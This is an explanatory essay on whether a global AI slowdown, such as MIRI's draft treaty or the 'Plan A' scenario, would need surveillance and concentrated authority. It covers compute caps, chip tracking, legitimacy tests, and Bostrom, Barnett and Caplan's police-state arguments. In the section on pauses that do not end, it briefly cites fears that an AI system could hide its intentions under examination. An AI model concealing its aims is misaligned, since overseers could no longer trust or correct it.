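# Power concentration and legitimacy risks of a global AI slowdown

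## What a global AI slowdown would require and three objections to it

In a global AI slowdown, states agree to limit how fast or how far artificial intelligence may advance, and each state can check that the others keep to the limit. The agreement, its monitoring and its penalties make up a slowdown regime. Most people who propose such a regime worry that companies could build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. They also doubt that any company or country will slow down while its rivals carry on.

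Two groups have written detailed plans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt work towards more capable general AI, potentially for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the control problem. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose best-known member is former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. It contains "Plan A", a scenario intended as a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

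Plan A proposes a slowdown in the strict sense, a "verified slowdown" as quoted in Axios' *First look*. Companies keep building better systems under a ceiling that the two governments raise together. Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause, which fits some parts of the scenario better than the whole. The difference between a pause and a slowdown matters for the objections below. A halt leaves one very large decision, when to lift it, while a slowdown requires repeated decisions about how far the ceiling may rise, and somebody must have the authority to make each one.

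### What a cap limits

Training builds an AI model: a computer adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model, each time a user asks it something. Both consume computing power, or compute, and the usual cap is a limit on the compute that a developer may spend on training one model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The total for a training run comes from multiplication:

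total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running

Suppose a developer has a thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. In 30 days at 40 percent of top speed, they perform about 10^24 operations (FLOP). A hundred such chips need ten months to reach the same total. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have run can therefore calculate the most computation that any training run there could have used, without seeing the model.

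Governments would struggle to verify direct limits on dangerous capabilities, though they might prefer them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists that does not state the UN's own position, finds that current techniques for examining a model's internals cannot reliably prove anything to another party. The brief gives five reasons for counting compute instead. Frontier AI requires it. Large data centres are physical and hard to hide. States can withhold chips, unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Engineers can measure compute. Finally, very few firms supply it, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

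Compute is still only a proxy for capability, and it becomes a less accurate one each year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, eventually towards what consumer computers can reach, or slow algorithmic progress too. This is why the MIRI agreement also restricts some research.

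A cap on training can leave ordinary use of AI alone only while no existing model is dangerous to run. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, or that could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would take "more invasive measures". They designed their treaty in 2025 for a world without such models. Governments that start a slowdown later would probably have to monitor people's use of AI more closely.

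The cap must also bind every country able to exceed it. The same source estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without wider enforcement, the next competitor might catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Developers could also rent data-centre capacity in a country outside the agreement. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario who speaks only for himself, treats other countries' membership as a courtesy, arguing that none of them can do much with AI anyway. That is plausible only while the United States and China control where the chips go.

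### From finding chips to punishing breaches

Enforcement takes four steps. Inspectors cannot check chips that they have not found, so the search comes first.

1. Find the existing chips. Intelligence and police agencies would combine sales records, mandatory reports, power-consumption data, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think voluntary declarations would not be enough, because Washington would assume that Beijing was hiding chips and Beijing would assume the same of Washington.
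2. Track new chips from the factory onwards. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them. Governments would tell these firms to supply licensed customers only, and send auditors to watch the deliveries.
3. Check what the chips are doing. Owners would move all but small collections into monitored facilities. Inspectors there would establish whether the chips were running inference or training, and whether any training stayed under the cap.
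4. Punish breaches. States outside the regime would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. The MIRI agreement also leaves room for unspecified "other means" of disrupting a project that continues regardless.

These steps differ widely in technical readiness. Inspectors could count chips and install security cameras immediately if states let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Experts disagree about whether verification can be built into the chips themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some estimate it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

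### Three objections

Critics often conflate three objections. The surveillance objection is that governments would have to monitor computing so closely that they would end up monitoring people. The authority objection is that somebody must set the cap, grant exceptions, judge breaches and order penalties, and if the economy depends on AI, this would give a few states or one international body power over everyone else. The third objection is that a cap would preserve existing advantages, because those behind may not catch up.

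Each of these objections could apply to a regime without the other two. If each government read its own citizens' messages to AI systems and passed only totals to its treaty partners, surveillance would be severe but there would be no central authority. An international office that licensed every chip sale would have enormous authority without reading anyone's messages. If all states voted on a common cap and verified it by counting chips, the countries with the most chips would still keep their advantage.

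The amount of surveillance a regime involves depends on what its inspectors collect. A register of data centres reveals little about citizens. Epoch AI, a research group, already maps such sites from satellite images and public information, and 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* reports that its map covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide as of November 2025. The group concluded, partly from Elon Musk's posts, that 110,000 Nvidia processors were operating at one site, but this does not reveal what any user typed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that power meters and network monitors added to a data centre also cannot show what the chips are computing.

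The prompts users send to a model reveal a great deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would make AI traffic readable to governments in a world where people use AI to start businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* expects that registers and meters would not be enough, because totals such as training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not suffice to catch covert development. If that is right, the need to detect covert development would push even a government with no bad intentions towards closer inspection.

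The plans' own supporters concede a good deal about authority. Scher and colleagues say a government could abuse parts of their proposed agreement, including centralised AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers. The United States and China would lead that agreement. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

The least obvious of the three is that a slowdown can freeze existing advantages, since a cap can favour whoever leads even if it is the same for everyone. The MIRI agreement would let people go on using current AI but forbid new training runs above a compute limit that several existing models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already exceed. A company that owns such a model would keep it, while a newcomer could not train an equally capable one unless better algorithms brought that capability under the limit.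 Limiting the size of a single training run would also not change how concentrated the ownership and supply of hardware are. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute, and that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026.

The leading country may still see a cap as a loss, because it could no longer pull further ahead. Scher and colleagues count the American lead in AI among the things their agreement would give up. According to Astral Codex Ten, China is likely to accept Plan A partly because an "enforced tie" suits the country that is behind. A cap can therefore favour the second-placed country over the first, and both over everyone else. A slowly rising cap leaves more room for catching up than a fixed one, if the countries further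 back can get chips.

### Power concentration and four tests of legitimacy

Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. In a slowdown regime, power concentration means that this ability shifts to a small group that others cannot check. Stead and Hobbs focus on a narrower and more extreme case, in which AI lifts a small group to power, the group severely disempowers most people, and nobody can reverse the result. A slowdown regime might never fit that description, since its officials would draw their power more from controlling chips than from using AI. Reversibility still matters, because a council whose mandate expires unless its members renew it is less worrying than one that nobody can dissolve.

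People may question the legitimacy of even a body whose power is well checked. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish between normative legitimacy, which is the right to rule, including making rules and penalizing violations, and sociological legitimacy, which is the widespread belief that an institution has that right. A slowdown regime would need both, since a treaty that most of the world regards as an imposition would be hard to sustain for decades. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states is not enough to make an institution legitimate and that global democracy is out of reach for now, so they propose a mixed standard. The four tests below draw on that standard: consent, fair procedure, accountability and results.

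A regime has consent if those under its rules have agreed to them and continue to agree. Buchanan and Keohane argue that undemocratic states which violate their citizens' rights have no legitimacy to pass on. They also doubt the consent of weak states to bodies such as the World Trade Organization, because staying out would harm these states so much that joining is hardly voluntary. They presume that legitimacy requires the ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights, but do not think this consent is sufficient. This standard is a problem for any regime with China as a founding member. Sanctions against countries that refuse to join would also weaken the consent of small states by making it less voluntary.

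Buchanan and Keohane's standard includes two requirements close to fair procedure, though it has no test by that name. They are institutional integrity and a duty to justify important policies in public. An institution has integrity if its conduct does not depart grossly from its professed rules and goals. They cite the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s relaxed enforcement of its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A slowdown regime would fail in the same way if its inspectors treated a suspicious data centre in Virginia more gently than one in Brazil.

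In their analysis, accountability has three parts: standards that officials must meet, information that lets others judge whether they have met them, and the ability of those others to penalize failure. It also matters whom an institution answers to, since the World Bank was for a long time highly accountable, but to its largest donors. A slowdown regime would find it especially hard to provide enough information, because much of its evidence would come from intelligence services and confidential inspections. Buchanan and Keohane accept that secrecy is sometimes justified, but they put the burden of proof on whoever wants it and presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withholds what outsiders need to assess it.

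The test of results is whether the institution delivers benefits that people could not get without it, and whether some feasible alternative would do significantly better. Buchanan and Keohane also require that the institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which they list as physical security, subsistence and a fairly thin notion of liberty (freedom from slavery, servitude and forced occupations). Privacy is not on the list, so a critic who wants to condemn a regime for its surveillance would have to argue for adding it, or show that the surveillance leads to violations of the listed rights.

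On this account, an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more fully it meets the substantive conditions (benefit, integrity and the human-rights floor). Buchanan and Keohane allow that it could fail one or two of them and still be legitimate if there is no acceptable alternative, the situation without it is grim enough, and it is able and willing to correct its faults. Scher and colleagues argue similarly when they defend their agreement as less dangerous than a race in which companies and states develop AI without an enforced international cap. Even if they are right about the race, they would still have to show that someone could correct the regime once it controlled the chips.

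## The argument that a lasting ban needs mass surveillance and world government

The fear of a regime that nobody could correct is older than both plans. The argument usually starts from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which mentions AI only in passing and rejects a general halt to technology. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked what would protect humanity if some future invention turned out to be ruinous by default. He answered that only very thorough policing and strong global governance would give general protection. Critics of an AI ban have since used this answer to argue that a lasting ban, if it requires such means, may be worse than the danger it is supposed to prevent.

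### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one through luck, and that a technology cannot be uninvented once it is drawn.

Bostrom's main illustration is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know that a bomb would take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. A ban on nuclear physics would fail, because scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method and no government could get rid of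 all glass and metal. Even his optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, paid informants and police raids on homes.

The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

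- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types.

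| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons | Preventive policing in every state |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that pays | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many actors each do a little damage | A far worse form of global warming | Global governance, with penalties after the fact |
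| 0 | Everyone acts in good faith and overlooks a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, perhaps |

In a note, he suggests that a race to build superintelligence could be a real case of type 2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

### The panopticon, and how far Bostrom endorses it

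Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police them better, or govern states better. He thinks stopping technology altogether would be close to impossible, and a catastrophe if it worked, but he favours slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Controlling materials works when a weapon needs uranium, but would fail if one could be made from something as common as glass. Changing motives would achieve little against type 1 vulnerabilities, since a single attacker might be enough to cause mass destruction. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to do so would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

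That leaves policing and governance, and neither can replace the other. A government that monitors its citizens perfectly can still launch a first strike, and a treaty among governments does not stop a lone attacker. The worst cases would require both. Bostrom imagines a biological weapon that could kill billions after one malicious use. If such a weapon existed, a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else.

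He sketches how the policing might work and calls it the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and machines and human overseers monitor the officers for abuse.

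Bostrom says the system could cover the world for less than 1 percent of global GDP if it cost about $140 per person a year. He supposes the price might fall to that level, but does not estimate what the tags would cost today.

Bostrom endorses all this only as a "pro tanto" reason, one that counts in favour of a policy but that other reasons may outweigh, and the paper does not judge the overall balance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that a surveillance system kept on standby amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a captured world government might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. Readers have missed these limits. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised his plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote",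 though its author conceded in the comments that the wording was sloppy.

Bostrom's paper is less cautious about legitimacy. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, even by means that were not fully legitimate. Such a regime would fail the test of consent.

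### The argument turned against an AI ban

Bostrom wanted policing and governance so that technology could safely continue, and Matthew Barnett used the same reasoning to argue against stopping AI. In an essay for the *AI Pause Debate 2023*, a series on the same forum, Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 percent. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date.

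Barnett concluded that a global police state was plausibly the only way to sustain such a pause for more than a few decades, though he called this conclusion uncertain. He did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state, and he would accept one himself if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of that, partly because GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, seemed to understand ordinary morality about as well as an adult.

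The economist Bryan Caplan gives the reason to fear that a police state would be permanent. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended. He argues that change came when Stalin and Mao were succeeded by leaders who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Economic failure does not explain the change, because Stalin and Mao were secure in power while millions starved, and both ruled until they died.

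Caplan thinks these later leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, but it would then fall behind economically and militarily. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind, and its officials would have no direct evidence that another way of life was possible.

He also describes how the world might drift into this. A global environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, since so much of the economy affects the environment. An agency that controlled advanced computing could expand the same way.

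The technology investor Peter Thiel gave the best-known public version of this argument in a lecture series in San Francisco in autumn 2025. He argued in religious terms that the Antichrist would win power over the world by promising safety from catastrophes such as nuclear war and runaway AI. The lectures brought the argument a much larger audience but little new evidence. Caplan had already warned in 2008 that "overblown doomsday worries" might become the rationale for world government.

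Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper to build, so more and more people will be able to build it.
2. One state, company or group that builds it is enough to defeat a ban.
3. Governments must therefore monitor everyone who could build it, which will eventually mean anyone with a computer.
4. The monitoring must last as long as the ban, and the ban has no natural end.
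5. Only a world government could impose such monitoring on every country, and if it became tyrannical nobody could remove it.

### Falling costs

Barnett relies on two trends, cheaper computation and better algorithms. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. He calculates that even if an international ban raised hardware prices by 1,000 percent, further progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. In computer vision, by one estimate, the computation needed for a given performance halves every nine months. He also points out that the human brain runs on 12 watts, so human-level intelligence does not in principle require a data centre. He suggests that 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023, should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI.

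The figure is a guess about how far the required computation could eventually fall, with no date attached. DeepSeek-R1 took more computation than that and cannot do everything a person can.

The trend in hardware prices is also poor evidence against a regime that controls the chip factories. Chips get cheaper because companies keep paying for new designs and plants. Governments able to restrict chip sales could restrict those investments too. Barnett's calculation assumes that hardware progress would continue at its old pace under a ban.

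Algorithms are a much more serious problem for supporters of a ban. Researchers can find improvements through small experiments and publish them online. Barnett argues that stopping this would require police to suppress what people ordinarily regard as free speech, and that a register of chips would not help.

AI's type in Bostrom's classification depends on how far the cost of building dangerous systems falls. As long as only states and large companies can build them, AI is a type 2a problem. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help much with such problems and thinks it could make them worse. The remedy is an agreement among a small number of powerful actors. The panopticon becomes relevant only if dangerous AI becomes so cheap that anyone can build it. The police-state argument is therefore strong against a ban that has to last beyond that point and much weaker against one that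 ends before it.

### Whether one defector is enough

Barnett compares a country that refuses to join a ban with a tax haven. Governments have tried for years to get rid of tax havens, but they survive because each one profits from its low rates. A country that developed advanced AI alone might gain far more. He suggests that it could perhaps become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

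The temptation may well be that large, but an AI haven is harder to set up than a tax haven. A government can create a tax haven by passing a law, whereas an AI haven needs chips, which at present the government would have to buy from suppliers that the regime's members control. Large states also tolerate tax havens, but they would probably not tolerate a project they believed could kill everyone.

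Inspectors also have time to stop a violation. An attacker in Bostrom's easy-nukes world could build a bomb before anyone noticed, so the police would have to catch every attempt in advance. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so inspectors could discover a breach and stop it before training finished. They lose this advantage once training succeeds. Barnett notes that people could copy a finished system cheaply, perhaps onto ordinary consumer devices, and no inspector could recall all the copies. A single defector is therefore enough to defeat the ban if it finishes training a dangerous system before anyone stops it. This risk is a good reason to watch large collections of chips closely, but it does not yet justify watching everybody.

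Supporters of a pause in the 2023 debate had a narrower target. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger (2023) called for a pause on large training runs under a multilateral agreement centred on countries and international corporations. In Bostrom's terms, these supporters treat chips as uranium, and the comparison holds as long as dangerous training needs large numbers of specialised chips.

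Another chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book discusses biotechnology companies that make DNA to order and screen the orders for dangerous sequences. A single company that did not screen could supply anybody with harmful material, so one defector would be enough to defeat the safeguard, as in the argument about an AI ban. The proposed remedies are to license all the suppliers or to send every order through an international clearing house. Neither involves watching the general public, but both leave a few officials with a record of what scientists are ordering, and a licensing authority for AI computing might hold similar records.

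### Pauses that do not end

The simplest reply to the police-state argument is that a pause can be temporary. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining genes from different organisms (recombinant DNA), and the 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous also ended. Barnett cites both cases himself. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the 2023 debate, describes an AI pause that would last only until a regulatory agency was in place.

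Barnett counters with cases in which restrictions lasted. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a permanent phase-out. American law allows new nuclear plants, but strict regulation has helped keep the country's nuclear capacity roughly flat since 1990. He expects an AI pause to last too, for two reasons. Many people fear that an AI system could hide its intentions even under close examination, and he sees no way to rule this out, perhaps for decades. Computing power would also accumulate during a pause, so lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in capability, and governments would hesitate to take that risk. Limiting chip production as well would reduce this second danger.

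Barnett's evidence can also be used against his argument. His examples of bans that became permanent include the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and the many national bans on human cloning, which have lasted for decades without a world government or a police state. His best answer is that no country expected to become immensely rich by cloning people. The title of Jeffrey Heninger's essay in *AI Pause Debate 2023*, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, states the opposite of Barnett's expectation.

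Plan A's ten-year slowdown is shorter than the "few decades" in Barnett's conclusion, and his argument applies more strongly to the much longer MIRI agreement. But even after a short pause, chip monitoring continues if a regulator takes over, and a later government could use that monitoring for other purposes.

Bostrom (2026) has since examined how long to wait, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considering only the interests of people alive today. On that view delay does great harm, because people die of ageing and disease while they wait for superintelligence that might have saved them. He compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". His models suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.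 He adds in the abstract that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

This somewhat supports a short pause late in development and weighs heavily against a ban of several decades. However, in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that an overall judgment would have to include other important factors, and that he set aside the analysis of how to minimise existential risk. In a reply to a reader there, he says the focus on existing people is not his all-things-considered view. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

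### From a treaty to a world government

Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. Caplan admits that these are guesses, and nobody could check them, but in his estimates almost all of the risk comes from the loss of independent countries.

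Countries that join a treaty on computing remain independent. They keep their own armies, courts and any elections they hold, and officials in a dictatorship can still see that people elsewhere live better. A slowdown regime therefore starts close to Caplan's 0.1 percent case. He would answer that it might not stay there, because it could grow the way he expects a powerful environmental agency to grow.

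Even a full world government need not become a tyranny. A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, shares Caplan's worry but guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of creating a world government is "far less than 50%". He still considers the risk grave enough to count against the idea. Hughes (2008) objected in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* that people who stress the risks of government forget that there are "also risks of anarchy". Caplan partly agrees, writing that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, but he objects to people who are too sure that it is doomed.

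Caplan thinks more surveillance would not by itself make a tyranny last longer. Twentieth-century regimes kept their populations in fear without advanced technology. The people who brought them down were secret sceptics inside the ruling party, whom street cameras would not have exposed. He worries more about tools that could reveal what officials privately think. By that standard, a register of chips poses little danger, but government access to what officials ask their AI systems could be much more useful to a dictator.

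The strongest part of Caplan's argument concerns competition between states. A dictatorship that closes itself off normally falls behind freer countries. A worldwide cap on AI would reduce that disadvantage, because no freer country could use better AI to pull ahead. Caplan also thinks totalitarianism would be more stable in a world divided among a few totalitarian states than it was in the last century, since each would only have to keep pace with other stagnant societies. A cap run by the United States and China is far from that world, but while it lasted it would protect the Chinese government from one form of outside pressure, even if inspectors never read a private message.

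## The MIRI agreement and the monitoring of chips and researchers

Scher and colleagues accept much of Barnett's argument about falling costs. They propose stopping the research that lowers those costs, so that governments can monitor large collections of chips and a fairly small profession of researchers instead of everyone with a computer.

The details of the agreement determine how narrow the monitoring would stay. Scher and colleagues set them out in fifteen draft articles, with notes on each, and describe their numbers as best guesses.

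### Limits on training

The draft agreement would allow training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and ban anything larger. It would set a lower limit of 10^23 for further training of an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Governments cannot recall them, but they can forbid large modifications.

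Before a training run that needs approval, the developer must report its code, its data and an estimate of the computation it will use to the Coalition Technical Body, the office that would administer the agreement. American and Chinese inspectors must then be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. These rules cover every member country, so a Brazilian university that wanted to train a mid-sized model would need permission from both Washington and Beijing. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

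The draft's definitions require the parties to assume that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The presumption would also cover a university that exceeded the limits by mistake. A later article allows military action against attempts to build superintelligence.

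### Sixteen chips

The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep the hardware in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count toward the same total if they are in the same place or share a fast network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, but MIRI's *Summary* compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners could still own their chips and use them remotely, though small clusters would have to move to a larger site.

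The limit works by slowing illegal training. At about 40 percent of top speed, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 156 million seconds, or 5 years

Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume that the chips run at 50 percent of top speed and use a less precise number format, which doubles their speed. On either calculation, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could within weeks finish a run that legally needs approval, as they acknowledge. A run large enough to be banned outright would take years.

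Governments would first have to find the clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate how long this would take and which methods would help most within each country:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration | Most useful domestic methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
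| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Mandatory reports, inspections, interviews, compensation, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reports, compensation, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

The search becomes more like police work as clusters get smaller. Satellites can detect a data centre with 100,000 chips, but finding 16 chips in an office may take an undercover officer posing as a buyer. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the black market may be large. Their timetable conflicts with their treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to find and move every cluster above the limit. Even so, this part of the regime mainly affects companies, universities and chip dealers, and a person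 with a gaming computer could ignore it.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they must verify that nobody is using them for illegal training. One method is to connect the chips with cables too slow for training but fast enough for inference, which reveals nothing about users' messages. Another is to rerun some of a data centre's declared work, which could expose private data unless the inspectors use checks designed to protect it. The draft lets the technical body choose the methods, which a footnote says should be secure and narrow in scope "when possible".

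The agreement could give foreign inspectors less physical access to military and intelligence data centres than to other data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might see this as unfair. It is also risky, because a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at a military site.

### Why the draft restricts research

A limit of 16 chips is useful only while 16 chips cannot train a dangerous model. If algorithms improve by a factor *g* every year, governments would have to lower the limit at the same rate to keep a given capability out of reach of unmonitored owners:

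chips allowed after *t* years = 16 ÷ *g*^*t*

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of threefold annual progress. At that rate, the limit would fall to 5.3 H100 chips after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would soon apply to home computers too.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time until the limit is one H100 | Time until the limit is one home computer |
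|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| 5-fold | 1.7 years | 2.4 to 3.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 1.7 to 2.2 years |

Only the threefold rate comes from the 2024 estimate. The other two are hypothetical and show how much depends on it.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limits below the level at which they expect danger, so these figures do not mean that anyone could train a dangerous AI at home within five years. But nobody knows where that level is, and the safety margin would shrink over time. If the present limits were 100 times stricter than necessary, threefold annual progress would use up the margin in just over four years, and tenfold annual progress would do so in two.

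Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery during the halt would reduce the safe limit from 16 chips to about two with little warning.

Governments could respond by monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable". The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

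- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many scattered machines, or to get round the limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. The technical body would class each restricted project as either banned or controlled. Governments would monitor controlled projects. The draft bars members from helping with banned research in any way, expressly including teaching and publishing.

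This supports Barnett's prediction that a lasting ban would require governments to suppress what people ordinarily regard as free speech. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". As a precedent, they cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues also cite American arms-export rules, which the government used to restrict private cryptography until 1996.

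The precedents show that governments can impose secrecy on a field of research, but they are weak evidence of whether secrecy would work for AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their precedents in general. Private companies and the public already have much of the relevant knowledge.

### Watching researchers

Under the draft, each government would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the restricted subjects and punishes those who break the restrictions. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, along with people who used to do restricted work, and track where they are employed. The officials could also place auditors inside organisations that might be doing banned research. Intelligence agencies would also look for secret projects.

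A researcher's own government may sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct. This protects the researcher from foreign officials but makes the interview a poor place to reveal a secret state project. Anyone who wants to reveal one would have to rely on the draft's whistleblower rules, which include confidential reporting channels, asylum for the whistleblower's family, and a ban on enforcing non-disclosure agreements against whistleblowers.

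Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. A different version of the treaty accompanies the book. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let the treaty agency monitor researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their employment, and it covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The MIRI agreement does not include tracking researchers' whereabouts, and it restricts other kinds of AI only if they could lead towards superintelligence.

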